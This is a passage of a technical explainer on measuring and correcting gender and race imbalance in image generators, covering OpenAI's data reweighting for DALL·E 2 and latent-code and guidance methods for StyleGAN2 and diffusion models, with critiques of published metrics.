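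The reweighted images were of slightly lower quality. Choi and colleagues also note that features other than gender became less varied, because the generator had to learn what men look like from fewer photographs.

### Why the classifier had to be weak

Choi and colleagues wanted their classifier to be as accurate as possible, and it came close to the theoretical optimum. This was safe in their setup because the two datasets differed only in their proportions of women and men, so the classifier had nothing else useful to learn.

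OpenAI's filtered dataset, by contrast, was the unfiltered one with some images removed. A powerful classifier could learn the filter's rule and assign every rejected image to the unfiltered dataset, but those images are no longer available for training. The remaining images appear in both datasets. Since the filter keeps 95% of the data, each remaining image is 0.95 times as common in the unfiltered dataset as in the filtered one, whatever it shows. They would all get a weight of 0.95, which would leave the bias unchanged. In the cat-and-dog example, all remaining photos would get a weight of 0.375, and two thirds of them would still be cats.

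OpenAI therefore used a linear probe, a single linear layer on top of a small CLIP model's features. A classifier this simple can detect that pictures of women have become rarer, but it is unlikely to learn exactly which ones the filter removes.

How weak the classifier should be is a matter of judgement. Suppose a dataset has 100 photos of women, 20 at the beach and 80 in offices, and a filter removes 12 of the beach photos and 2 of the office photos. A classifier that recognises only women would give each remaining photo a weight of about 1.16, which restores the number of women but leaves fewer of them at the beach. A classifier that also recognises beaches would give the eight remaining beach photos a weight of 2.5 and the office photos a weight of about 1.03. This restores the original mix, including any overrepresentation of women in swimwear, and relies heavily on eight photos. OpenAI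 did not say which kinds of pictures received large weights, so it is hard to know which case is closer to what happened.

Large weights could also encourage memorisation. In the same post, OpenAI reports that earlier versions of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training images that had many near-duplicates. OpenAI solved this by removing the near-duplicates, but giving an image a weight of 4 has much the same effect as adding three copies of it. The post does not discuss whether heavily weighted images were more likely to be reproduced.

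### What the weights restored

OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model with the new weights. On the prompts where it had noticed a bias, the outputs became much more like those of the unfiltered model. OpenAI then repeated the caption count, multiplying each word by the weight of its image. The post reports that "man" was now 1% less frequent than before filtering and "woman" 1% more frequent, but these figures may be swapped, because the same sentence lists the earlier values in the opposite order. Either way, the ratio of the two words was within about 2% of its original value. Most of the other keywords OpenAI checked also moved closer to their original frequencies.

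Checking the weights with words is better evidence than a count made by the classifier that set them, because the weights come from images. The check is not fully independent of the weights, though, because CLIP learned its features from images paired with captions.

Captions are also only a proxy for the people in the pictures. A photo captioned "our new ceo" adds nothing to the count of either word, so the overall frequencies could be right even if nearly all the CEOs were still men. The count also covers only the weighted training data, and OpenAI published no figures for the generated images.

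Even perfect reweighting would only have restored the balance of the unfiltered data, which was itself skewed. If 80% of the CEO photos showed men before filtering, perfect reweighting would bring the share back to 80%, and the fairness discrepancy from an even split would still be 0.42. OpenAI said that correcting the original bias was beyond the scope of this work. It later introduced a separate technique for showing people of more diverse backgrounds, described in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*.

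### Filtering less in DALL·E 3

According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery when preparing the next model's training data, and relied more on narrow ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This enlarged the training set and, OpenAI wrote, reduced the model's bias against generating women. Unlike reweighting, this approach keeps harmless photographs that the old filters would have discarded.

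The system card gives no figures for the effect on gender, but it reports that the people DALL·E 3 drew by default tended to be White, female and young, so a general shortage of women was no longer the problem. That change can't be attributed to the filters alone, because much else had changed between the two models. The overall tendency is also weak evidence of how DALL·E 3 depicted people in particular occupations.

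Relaxing the training filters means that later safeguards must catch more racy content. DALL·E 3 runs a classifier on its finished images. If the classifier detects a racy image, the system generates the image again, using classifier guidance to steer away from such content. The rate of racy images fell to 0.7% on prompts designed to provoke them.

This could bring the gender problem back at a later stage. OpenAI found that unrequested racy content was especially noticeable in images of women, so their pictures are probably steered more often. The classifier is a small network on top of CLIP features, like the detector that wrongly flagged 18.5% of women in the GCC photographs. If it makes similar mistakes, guidance will alter harmless pictures of women too. OpenAI reported the classifier's accuracy but did not break it down by gender. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative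 Models*, a 2023 paper, recommends designing the filter to block explicit images while keeping the difference in treatment between social groups as small as possible.

### Newer filters and their side effects

Quality filters can also reduce the share of women in training data. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) studied one in *Who's in and who's out?* that keeps the 30% of web images that best match their captions according to CLIP. Among about 11,000 images with a single face, a commercial face classifier counted 42.1% more men than women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. The share of women therefore fell from 41.3% to 37.9%, a larger relative shift than OpenAI measured in its captions, although the counting methods differ. The filter was especially likely to remove older women.

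Text filters can have similar effects. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) found that a common list of banned words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women in web text and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. Two quality filters removed more mentions of men instead, so the direction of the skew depends on the filter.

Developers still use filters that tolerate many false alarms. *MONET* (2026), a large open dataset for text-to-image models, excludes any image flagged by at least one of several detectors. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, lists "censorship bias" as a separate type of bias, in which filters suppress or alter content about certain identities.

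In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured how much such filters improve safety by training the same text-to-image model on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. Removing the 1.2% of images that one safety classifier flagged reduced unsafe outputs from 20.6% to 16.6% on a test made up mostly of adversarial prompts. Keeping only images that four classifiers all considered safe discarded another 14.7% of the data and lowered the rate to 13.6%. On ordinary prompts, about 1% of the outputs were unsafe with or without filtering.

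In OpenAI's experiment, the model trained on filtered data produced fewer women even for the ordinary prompt "a ceo". A strict filter may therefore mainly help against people who try to provoke unsafe images, while affecting the gender balance of images for everyone else. Friedrich and colleagues trained mostly on synthetic images, so their models might not show the same gender shift as models trained on web photographs. Filtering did not worsen their quality measures, including FID, but none of these measures tracks how many women and men appear in the images. Researchers could now count them, since the trained models and generated images are available.

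## Choosing the starting codes of a face generator: StyleGAN2

OpenAI could reweight its training data because it was training the generator itself. Most people only have a generator that is already trained. Between about 2020 and 2023, before diffusion models took over, this was usually a GAN. Researchers corrected its biases without changing its weights. They used a classifier to learn which latent codes produce which kinds of faces, then changed the codes they fed into the generator.

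The usual test case was StyleGAN2, a face generator from NVIDIA. It converts each random code into a long list of numbers, the *style channels*, which control the layers that produce the image. *FairStyle* (Karakas, Dirik and colleagues, 2022) classified 10,000 faces from a version trained on FFHQ, a collection of portraits from Flickr, and found that 42% were male, 70% were young and 20% wore glasses. The shares in the training photographs were nearly the same (42%, 72% and 22%), so these results show little sign of the bias amplification that *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining* (Tan, Shen and Zhou, 2020) attributes to pretrained GANs.

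Tan and colleagues proposed an early correction of this kind. For each attribute value, they edited random codes towards it, filtered the results with a classifier and fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the remaining codes. Drawing equally often from each mixture balances the output. They presented the method as a baseline and warned that any such correction might introduce new biases.

Papers from this period measure balance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from an even split. For *n* groups with shares *p*(*y*), it is

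$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \;=\; \sum_{y=1}^{n} p(y)\,\log\big(n\,p(y)\big)$$

Perfect balance gives 0. The maximum is log *n*, which is 0.69 for two groups and 1.95 for seven. A 60/40 split gives 0.02 and an 80/20 split gives 0.19. Near balance, the value shrinks with the square of the gap, so very small values can make the groups seem closer to balance than they are.

### Reweighting the codes: PromptGen

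Wu, Motamed and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Visual Prompt*, introduced PromptGen, which gives every code a weight. To balance race, it draws many codes *z*, generates an image *G*(*z*) from each, and records the classifier's probabilities γ for the racial groups. It then looks for coefficients β that bring the weighted average of these probabilities to the target μ:

$$w(z)=\exp\big(\beta^{\top}\gamma(G(z))\big),\qquad \frac{\sum_j w(z_j)\,\gamma(G(z_j))}{\sum_j w(z_j)}=\mu$$

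If the classifier gives every image a score of 0 or 1, these weights are proportional to the correction weights. Otherwise, PromptGen still makes the average score match the target, but that average includes the classifier's errors, so the true shares can differ from the target.

Next, PromptGen trains a small invertible network *f*, which turns ordinary Gaussian noise ε into codes that follow the weighted distribution. Training minimises the average of

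$$-\log\Big|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial \varepsilon}\Big| \;-\; \log p(z) \;-\; \lambda\,\beta^{\top}\gamma(G(z)),\qquad z=f(\varepsilon)$$

The first term rewards spreading the codes out, the second keeps them in the region the generator normally draws from, and the third favours codes with large weights. The classifier is no longer needed after training. In a test with text descriptions, PromptGen took 0.2 seconds per image, while a method that optimised each code separately took 4 to 22 seconds.

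In theory λ should be 1, but Wu and colleagues also tried 2. They used FairFace classifiers for both steering and counting. The table gives the KL divergence for StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ and on MetFaces, a set of faces from museum art.

| Training set and attribute | Uncorrected | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ, race | 0.860 | 0.286 | 0.099 |
| FFHQ, age | 0.597 | 0.357 | 0.172 |
| MetFaces, race | 1.624 | 0.687 | 0.189 |
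| MetFaces, age | 0.546 | 0.397 | 0.247 |
| MetFaces, gender | 0.019 | 0.000 | 0.005 |

With exact weights, λ = 1 would have brought the average scores to the target. The network *f* only approximates the weighted distribution, which may explain why race and age stopped well short. Doubling β helped with race and age but made gender slightly worse, probably by overshooting the target. For a classifier that is always certain, λ = 2 turns a 60/40 split into 40/60.

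Wu and colleagues report no quality score for the balanced faces. Their FID of 4, compared with 3 for the unmodified generator, comes from a separate experiment on head poses.

PromptGen can also correct its own results, because *f* and the generator together form a new generator. When CLIP steered the codes towards "a photo of a person without makeup", 81.6% of the faces were women's, although men wear makeup less often. Wu and colleagues think CLIP learned this association from captions, since people are more likely to mention that someone isn't wearing makeup if that person is a woman. A second network, trained on top of the first to balance gender, reduced the share of women to 49.3%.

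### Learning from a balanced list of codes

*Debiasing Pretrained Generative Models by Uniformly Sampling Semantic Attributes* (Gerych, Hickey and colleagues, 2023) presents a *distribution mapper* that needs no gradients from the generator or the classifier. The method generates images from random codes and sorts the codes into bins by the label the classifier gives each image. It then draws codes from the bins in suitable proportions and trains a second, much smaller GAN to produce similar codes, which become the input of the face generator.

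The method chooses the proportions to offset the classifier's errors. Suppose women make up 95% of the faces in the "woman" bin and 20% of those in the "man" bin. Taking a share *q* of the codes from the "woman" bin gives 0.95*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*) women, which is 50% at *q* = 0.4. Two groups can always be balanced exactly if the classifier is right more than half the time in each bin. With more groups, exact balance may be impossible, and the method then gets as close as it can. The calculation needs error rates for the generated faces. Gerych and colleagues derive these from published rates by assuming that the generated faces differ from the images used to measure those rates only in the share of each group.

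This corrects the count but can change which women appear. If 70% of the faces the generator produces by default are women, the classifier in this example mistakes about 10% of those women for men. After the correction, 24% of the women come from the "man" bin. If the classifier mostly misjudges women with short hair, the balanced set will contain far more short-haired women than before. Gerych and colleagues acknowledge that a biased classifier may shift the mix of images within each group, but they leave the problem to future work.

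Gerych and colleagues tested race balancing on Progressive GAN, an older face generator, and treated the classifier as accurate. The KL divergence over six groups fell from 0.68 to 0.41, compared with 0.49 for the best competing method and 0.60 for Tan and colleagues' method. White faces were still over-represented. The list of codes was balanced by construction, so the remaining skew must have arisen when the small GAN learned to imitate it. They report no quality score either.

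### Shifting a style channel: FairStyle

FairStyle changes the generator slightly instead of choosing codes. To find the channel that controls glasses, it takes 128 random faces, raises and lowers each style channel in turn by 10, and picks the channel that changes a glasses classifier's score the most. It then adds a constant to this channel in every image and tunes the constant by gradient descent until half the faces wear glasses. Unlike reweighting, this shift changes every face, including those whose label stays the same.

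Adding a constant to a channel can't correct biases in combinations of attributes, such as gender and glasses. For these, the amount added to one channel depends linearly on the value of the other. For example, women's faces can be shifted more towards glasses than men's.

For pairs of attributes, FairStyle cut the KL divergence from 0.250 to 0.0002 for gender and glasses, and from 0.279 to 0.026 for age and gender. PromptGen achieved a lower divergence for age and gender (0.0006) by generating the same number of images for each of the four combinations.

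It is unclear how well FairStyle's single-attribute balance holds on new samples, because the tuning probably used the same images as the count. The KL divergences, between 0 and 0.0000003, mean that the counts for glasses, smiling, age and gender were 0, 2, 3 and 4 faces away from exactly half of 10,000. A perfectly balanced generator would typically miss by about 50, and four independent counts this close would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

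The race results also need care because Karakas and colleagues balance each group against everyone else, not the groups against one another. With CLIP as the classifier, their correction for "black" raises the share of Black faces from about 2% (an uncorrected KL divergence of 0.603) to 50%. Separate corrections balance "asian" and "white" in the same way.

Of these three methods, only FairStyle has a published quality score for balanced faces. Its FID rose slightly, from 14.11 to 14.72, and some of that rise comes from the changed mix of faces rather than from worse image quality.

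### Why adding glasses also adds a hat

Editing a code towards one attribute often changes another, a problem known as *entanglement*. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky, 2020) illustrates it with glasses and hats. People often wear hats and sunglasses together in outdoor photographs, so a GAN trained on such photographs places the two attributes in similar directions of its code space. Moving a code towards glasses then also adds a hat.

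To measure the entanglement between attributes, Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 10,000 faces from a Progressive GAN and fitted a flat boundary in code space for each attribute. The unit vectors *w*_g and *w*_t are perpendicular to the boundaries for glasses and hats, and their inner product *c* measures how entangled the two attributes are. If *c* = 0.5, moving one unit along *w*_g towards glasses raises the hat score by half a unit.

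The remedy is to remove the hat component from the glasses direction and to move far enough that the glasses score changes sign:

$$z' \;=\; z \;-\; 2\,\frac{w_g^{\top}z+b_g}{1-c^2}\,\big(w_g-c\,w_t\big),\qquad c=w_g^{\top}w_t$$

Here *b*_g is the offset of the glasses boundary. The vector in the last bracket is perpendicular to *w*_t, so the hat score stays the same. Each code *z* is paired with a code *z*′ that has the opposite glasses score. In a set of such pairs, wearing a hat no longer predicts wearing glasses, at least as measured by the two linear boundaries.

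Ramaswamy and colleagues used the pairs to train fairer classifiers, not to balance a generator's output. Training with 160,000 pairs with gender flipped reduced the average gap between men's and women's false negative rates on 14 attributes from 16.7 to 13.9 percentage points. The margins of error are about five points, so the gain is uncertain. Adding generated faces without their twins made the gap larger than using no generated faces, so any benefit comes from the pairing, not the extra images.

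The formula protects only the named attribute, so everything else, such as age or background, can still change. Protection may also be weakest for rare combinations. Masculine faces with arched eyebrows make up 2.3% of the training photographs, and when the edit was meant to produce one, an ordinary eyebrow classifier's score changed by 0.41. The score changed by 0.09 when the edit was meant to produce a feminine face without arched eyebrows.

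### More sculptures in a museum generator

Reweighting codes to correct an attribute also changes any features correlated with it in the generator's output, even though the codes aren't moved along any direction. This is clear in the experiment with MetFaces, a dataset NVIDIA built from 1,336 faces in artworks from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. The uncorrected generator's KL divergence for race is 1.624, which means that one of FairFace's seven groups makes up at least 90% of the faces.

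PromptGen reduced this value to 0.189, but balancing race also produced more sculptures, as Wu and colleagues note in an appendix to *Generative Visual Prompt*. They suspect this happened because almost all the paintings and sketches in MetFaces show White people. They did not count the sculptures in the output or the portraits in the dataset, but the dataset links each face to its museum record, so others could check this explanation.

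A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 92% of the generated faces are White, and 10% of the White faces and 70% of the others are sculptures. Sculptures then make up about 15% of the output. Giving each of the seven groups an equal share raises this to 61%, even though the percentage of sculptures within each group stays the same.

A race classifier can't detect this change. A code's weight depends only on the race probabilities of its image, so a painting and a marble bust with the same probabilities get the same weight. The KL divergence is also computed from those probabilities, and would fall just as far if every added face were a bust. A second classifier for paintings and sculptures would reveal the problem but might not solve it. In the example, painted faces from the other six groups make up only 2.4% of the output, and holding sculptures at 15% would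 mean giving those faces an average weight of about 30.

The classifier may have contributed. FairFace was trained on photographs of people, and it might mistake dark bronze for dark skin. Some of the added sculptures would then be busts of White people classified as Black, and the true racial balance would be worse than the measured 0.189. Wu and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

### What changed with diffusion models

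Choosing the starting codes can also work for diffusion models. Gerych and colleagues applied their mapper to a diffusion model trained on CelebA-HQ, using a sampler that always turns the same starting noise into the same image. The KL divergence for three age groups fell from 0.411 to 0.130, while editing the codes along straight lines raised it to 0.525.

Most later methods adjust the image during generation and don't depend on style channels, which only StyleGAN-like generators have, or on flat boundaries in a code space. With guidance, an operator can also change the target without training anything new, whereas PromptGen and the mapper need a new network for each target. But guidance, unlike PromptGen, requires running the attribute network during sampling.

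The generator's training data still limits what it can produce. PromptGen produced distorted faces for "photo of a person yawning" because FFHQ contains few yawning people. Large text-to-image models are trained on many more kinds of people and scenes, but steering them also can't reliably supply what their training data lacks. Classifier errors remain too. The associations within each group also remain, so a diffusion model trained on MetFaces and balanced only for race would probably produce more sculptures too.

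## Steering single images or whole batches: Balancing Act

Steering a diffusion model changes a face's gender during generation, rather than settling it beforehand through the choice of starting codes, so the method also has to determine which faces change and when. In *Balancing Act*, Parihar and colleagues compared two approaches. One assigns each image a gender and steers the image towards it. The other steers a whole batch towards the desired gender proportions, without fixing in advance which images change. Most of their experiments used P2, a diffusion model trained on CelebA-HQ that produces about 68% women by default.

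### Assigning a gender to each face

Suppose the target is 50% men in a batch of 100 images. The simple approach is to apply classifier guidance towards "man" to 50 randomly chosen images and towards "woman" to the other 50. If guidance succeeded on every image, the batch would be exactly balanced.

Random assignment pushes far more faces towards the other gender than necessary. Without it, about 68 of the 100 would have become women, so turning 18 of them into men would be enough to balance the batch. Random assignment instead pushes 50 faces: 34 of the future women towards "man" and 16 of the 32 future men towards "woman".

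Many of those faces are hard to change. Parihar and colleagues sorted generated women into four groups by their distance from a gender classifier's decision boundary, then guided them towards "man". Faces in the two nearest groups converted cleanly, while those in the two farthest came out distorted. The nearer groups also had a better FID against real photographs of men.

Starting the push earlier doesn't solve this problem. In the first denoising steps the image is almost pure noise, so a classifier can't predict gender reliably. By the time it can, the diffusion model has already formed some facial features. If these are strongly feminine, the face is in one of the far groups, and pushing it towards "man" works against those features.

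### An attribute network inside the denoiser

P2's denoising network is a U-Net, in which an encoder compresses the noisy image into a narrow middle layer and a decoder expands it again. The middle layer's activations are called the *h-space*. Parihar and colleagues trained a linear classifier on these activations for each of 49 denoising steps.

Training the classifiers requires activations with known labels. To get these, the researchers took 2,000 photographs from CelebA-HQ and ran the sampler backwards from each one to noise, a procedure called DDIM inversion. The activations at every step received the label of the original photograph. Training took about eight minutes on one graphics card. The classifiers averaged 92.1% accuracy across the steps, and with only 500 photographs they still exceeded 90% at most steps. A deeper network reached 95.2%, but guidance with it took twice as long.

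The main alternative to h-space guidance, Universal Guidance, applies an ordinary image classifier to the denoiser's current estimate of the finished picture. This estimate is inaccurate early on, and the method was about seven times slower. With a classifier trained on 2,000 photographs, Universal Guidance slightly increased the gender skew. With one trained on all 30,000, it reduced the skew, but by less than h-space guidance did with 2,000.

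The labels used to train the attribute network are a possible weakness. For gender, Balancing Act used CLIP to find the 1,000 photographs most similar to "a male" and the 1,000 least similar, and it labelled race in the same way. The network therefore learned from the clearest examples, but batch guidance mostly changes faces near the boundary between classes. The network's accuracy on those faces may be lower than its average accuracy.

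### One push for the whole batch

Batch guidance denoises *N* images together. At each step, the attribute network *g* gives the probability of each attribute value *y* for every image, and the average over the batch estimates the current shares. A chi-square distance measures how far these are from the target shares *p*\*, and its gradient updates the activations *h*ᵢ of every image. With the chi-square distance in its usual form, the steps are

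$$\hat p_y=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_y(h_i),\qquad \mathcal L=\sum_y\frac{(\hat p_y-p^*_y)^2}{p^*_y},\qquad \tilde h_i=h_i-\gamma\,\nabla_{h_i}\mathcal L$$

Here γ is the guidance strength. The decoder turns the updated activations into a noise estimate, which the sampler uses for its next step.

Working out the gradient shows which faces change. Let *s*ᵢ be the score for "man" and *v* the direction in h-space that raises it. With an even target, the update becomes

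$$\tilde h_i \;=\; h_i+\frac{8\gamma}{N}\Big(\tfrac12-\hat p_{\text{man}}\Big)\,s_i(1-s_i)\,v$$

Per-image guidance instead follows the gradient of log *s*ᵢ, which is (1 − *s*ᵢ)*v*. The table compares the two, leaving out the factors that all images share.

| Score for "man" | Per-image push, 1 − *s* | Batch push, *s*(1 − *s*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

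Per-image guidance pushes most strongly on the faces that are hardest to convert, while batch guidance pushes a face on the boundary about 25 times as hard as one with a score of 0.01. This fits Parihar and colleagues' observation that batch guidance mainly converted faces from the two nearest groups, while per-image guidance tried to convert faces from all four. Batch guidance also weakens as the shares approach the target.

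The push is in the same direction for every face, so it also makes borderline men look more typically male. Unlike reweighting, which would show more of the generator's usual men, it turns borderline women into men. In the similar CelebA-HQ generator described earlier, nearly all the women but only half of the men looked young, so men made this way might look younger than the usual ones. The paper doesn't report the ages of the gender-balanced faces.

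### Results on CelebA-HQ

Parihar and colleagues generated 10,000 images for each method and attribute, with a target of 50%. They treated race as a choice between Black and White. To compute FID, they compared the images with 5,000 photographs balanced on the relevant attribute.

| Method | Gender FD | Gender FID | Race FD | Race FID | Eyeglasses FD | Eyeglasses FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
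| No guidance | 0.178 | 54.59 | 0.334 | 60.01 | 0.251 | 75.21 |
| Per-image guidance | 0.113 | 51.46 | 0.184 | 56.53 | 0.118 | 57.63 |
| Batch guidance | 0.049 | 50.27 | 0.113 | 52.38 | 0.014 | 51.78 |
| Latent editing | 0.001 | 37.40 | 0.214 | 42.69 | 0.330 | 75.04 |

The paper defines FD as a Euclidean distance, but its values seem to be the gap between one group's share and the target share. For the unguided generator, the gender FD is 0.178 against a target of 50% women and 0.478 against a target of 20%. The increase is exactly 0.30, the difference between the two targets, whereas a Euclidean distance would have grown by 0.42. An FD of 0.178 therefore means 67.8% women, and 0.049 means a share within five points of an even split.

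Batch guidance beat per-image guidance on both measures for all three attributes. If per-image guidance for gender failed equally often in both directions, the remaining skew is the original skew times the failure rate, which means about 63% of the attempted changes failed. Yet its FID for gender was only about one point worse than that of batch guidance, so the score barely reflected the distortions the researchers saw.

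The fall in FID partly reflects the change in proportions, since the reference photographs were balanced too. The same generator produced the unguided images in all three cases, but their FID ranges from 54.59 to 75.21 because the reference photographs differ. An appendix experiment that balanced gender and race together is more informative, because it used the unbalanced CelebA-HQ photographs as the reference. FID fell from 49.45 to 45.37, even though guidance moved the proportions away from the reference. This is reasonable evidence that guidance didn't damage image quality overall, but weaker evidence about variety, which the paper doesn't measure separately.

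Latent editing, which shifts the h-space activations in a fixed direction, balanced gender almost perfectly and had the lowest FID. But when Parihar and colleagues compared faces made from 20 random starting points, they saw artefacts and collapsed images. Either FID missed a serious loss of quality or those 20 faces were unrepresentative, and only a larger visual comparison could show which. Latent editing also worsened the eyeglasses imbalance, so it would not be a general solution even if its gender results were sound.

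Batch guidance has received similar criticism. *Debiasing Diffusion Models via Score Guidance* (Tiwary, Verma and Prathosh, 2026) reports that images made with it often have noticeable artefacts. The paper gives no count, and it presents a competing method.

### How large the batch must be

Parihar and colleagues repeated the gender experiment with batches of 2 to 200 images. This table gives a selection.

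| Batch size | FD | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.108 | 60.12 |
| 4 | 0.088 | 51.86 |
| 10 | 0.062 | 50.54 |
| 50 | 0.049 | 50.86 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 51.64 |
| 200 | 0.058 | 49.74 |

The researchers chose a batch size of 100, but the results show no clear trend beyond about 50. They attribute the poor results with small batches to having too few images to estimate the generator's proportions well. Tiwary and colleagues observed the same weakness and give the same explanation.

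Small batches also leave the method less choice about which faces to change. With a default share of 68% women, 46% of random pairs consist of two women, and one of them has to change however far she is from the classifier's boundary. These larger changes may be why FID at a batch size of 2 was worse than with no guidance. In a batch of 100, about 18 of the 68 women have to change, and these can be the ones nearest the boundary. With a single image, the method would be useless for an even target, since the loss is smallest when the face scores 0.5, meaning its gender is ambiguous.

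### Targets far from the default

An even split is a fairly easy target for this generator. Parihar and colleagues also tried two harder ones, 80% men and 90% Black faces. FD fell from 0.478 to 0.168 for gender and from 0.734 to 0.325 for race. The final values correspond to about 63% men and 57.5% Black faces, so the generator got much closer to both targets but remained well short of them. The 57.5% also includes brown-skinned faces, because the experiment had only two racial categories.

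The quartile experiment suggests why. Reaching 50% men requires changing about 26% of the women, but reaching 80% requires changing about 70% of them. For 90% Black faces, the method would have to change 88% of the White ones. That would include many faces far from the boundary, where the batch push is weakest and distortion is most likely. Razafindralambo and colleagues object more generally that methods of this kind reduce a distance to the target but are not guaranteed to reach it. Guidance strength also affects the result, though batch guidance offered a better trade-off between FD and FID than per-image guidance at every strength Parihar and colleagues tried.

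Partial success can still be useful. In one experiment, Parihar and colleagues trained a race classifier on 10,000 White and 1,000 Black faces. It recognised 75.8% of Black women and 70.3% of Black men. After they added 9,000 generated Black faces to the training set, these figures rose to 91.0% and 90.7%, while accuracy on White faces fell by about two percentage points. The generated faces evidently contained useful information about race, but the experiment didn't test whether repeating the 1,000 real photographs of Black faces would have produced part of the gain.

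### Several attributes and a misprinted table

Batch guidance can steer two attributes at once by using two attribute networks. Parihar and colleagues report that steering gender and race together lowered FD from 0.256 to 0.075. The first figure is exactly the average of the two single-attribute values, 0.178 and 0.334, so this score probably averages the gender skew and the race skew. If so, a set containing only White women and Black men in equal numbers would get a perfect score.

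A stricter test in the appendix set a target for each combination of attributes. FD fell from 0.684 to 0.224 for the four combinations of gender and race, and from 0.768 to 0.408 for the eight combinations of gender, race and eyeglasses. These values are on yet another scale. They are most likely sums of the absolute gaps for all groups, because one value in the same set of experiments, 1.444, is larger than a Euclidean distance between two sets of shares can be. If so, half of each value is the fraction of faces that would have to change group to meet the target, and that fraction fell from 34% to 11% with four groups and from 38% to 20% with eight.

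d'Audiffret and colleagues had less success with a combined target. They wanted to steer the CelebA-HQ generator towards dark-skinned women, and batch guidance didn't get there. They switched to per-image guidance, with every image assigned to "female" and "Black". When nearly every face has to change, there is little to gain from choosing the easy ones, and the weak push on distant faces becomes a disadvantage.

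*Balancing Act* supports no conclusion about attributes with more than two values. According to its text, batch guidance balances three age groups and four racial groups and beats per-image guidance in every case. But in the printed table, batch guidance increases the FD for age from 0.256 to 0.283 and does worse than per-image guidance on both attributes. All twelve numbers in this table also appear in the table for pairs of attributes, where the eight listed here for guidance are given as results for latent editing and Universal Guidance. Someone probably pasted the wrong rows, and the real results are missing. Tiwary and colleagues reprinted these numbers as a baseline, so the improvements they claim over batch guidance for age and four-way race are also unsupported.

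### A new generator needs new training images

When Parihar and colleagues moved to Stable Diffusion, an attribute network trained on CelebA-HQ photographs no longer worked. They blame the large difference between those photographs and Stable Diffusion's images, but publish no figures for the failed attempt.

To remedy this, the researchers generated 10,000 images with the prompts "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female" and trained a new network on the activations, using the prompts as labels. Guidance with this network reduced the gender skew, including for prompts about doctors and firefighters.

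Balancing Act does something similar for bird pictures. Stable Diffusion tends to draw crows on land and ducks on water. A network trained on generated pictures of land and water evened out the backgrounds for both birds, although the paper shows only examples. A network trained on one subject can thus work on another within the same generator, even though training on outside photographs failed.

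Labelling images by prompt takes little effort, but the network then learns whatever Stable Diffusion draws for "a male", which may include stereotyped clothes or hairstyles as well as faces. If a generator doesn't take text prompts, someone has to label images for it. Tiwary and colleagues list the need for labelled training data as one of the method's main limitations. They add that using another curated dataset instead may not work, because errors in the inversion can make the activations unreliable.

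### The 2026 re-run

d'Audiffret and colleagues ran the released code again on the same CelebA-HQ generator, with the published strength and batch size. They generated 10,000 images per attribute from one random seed. Batch guidance reduced FD from 0.257 to 0.043 for gender, from 0.606 to 0.182 for race and from 0.666 to 0.187 for eyeglasses.

These numbers aren't directly comparable with those from 2024. The re-run uses the full Euclidean distance, which is 1.41 times the gap between one group's share and 50%. It also assigns each face to one group instead of averaging probabilities. It uses CLEAM to correct the gender and eyeglasses results, but not the race results, which come from FairFace's White and Black outputs. Converting both sets of results into distances from a 50% share makes them easier to compare.

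| Attribute | 2024, unguided | 2024, guided | 2026, unguided | 2026, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 17.8 points | 4.9 points | 18.2 points | 3.0 points |
| Race | 33.4 points | 11.3 points | 42.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Eyeglasses | 25.1 points | 1.4 points | 47.1 points | 13.2 points |

The gender and race results both hold up well, although the two measurements of race disagree about the unguided generator. The agreement on race is useful because FairFace is a more independent check than the 2024 evaluation, which got its race labels from CLIP, the same model that had labelled the training images for the attribute network. The FIDs of the guided images were also close to the original ones, at 50.1 for gender, 52.0 for race and 50.5 for eyeglasses.

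The eyeglasses result changes the most. The 2024 figures imply that 25% of the unguided faces wore glasses, while the re-run found about 3%. In CelebA-HQ, only 1,468 of the 30,000 photographs, about 5%, show people with glasses. The original classifier may have often detected glasses on bare faces. If its average score for "glasses" was 0.97 on faces with glasses and 0.23 on faces without, it would turn a true 3% into a measured 25%, and the 37% that the re-run found after guidance into a measured 50%. The near-perfect FD of 0.014 may therefore come from the classifier's mistakes. This explanation is only a guess, but the same errors would account for both discrepancies.

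The re-run also helps show whether per-image guidance fails because each image has its own target or because targets are assigned at random. Score Guidance, the method of Tiwary and colleagues, gives each image a target but first checks which way the images are leaning. Its stronger version averages eight example images for each group. It then assigns the half-finished images closest to one average to that group and the rest to the other, and pulls each image towards its group's average.

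In the re-run by d'Audiffret and colleagues, this method reached a lower FD than batch guidance on every attribute (0.001 for gender, 0.012 for race and 0.075 for eyeglasses). Per-image targets can therefore produce accurate proportions if the assignment takes the images into account. But FID was 13 to 16 points worse than with batch guidance on the three attributes, and for gender it was 64.7, worse even than the unguided generator's 54.9. Pulling many faces towards the average of eight examples may reduce their variety, a trade-off that Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge. They had reported a gender FID of 34.6 for the same method, and d'Audiffret and colleagues suspect that the two papers used different reference photographs.

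## How hard to push: Jeffrey guidance and overshoot

Batch guidance and Score Guidance move a generator towards chosen proportions, but neither specifies exactly which distribution the finished faces should come from. Razafindralambo and colleagues specify that distribution first. Their method, Jeffrey guidance, turns the weighting rule into a gradient and adds it to each sampling step. In theory, the guidance strength should be 1. In their gender experiment, however, strength 1 closed only a little over half of the gap, strength 2 slightly overshot the target, and strength 8 produced 89% men.

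### Changing the shares and nothing else

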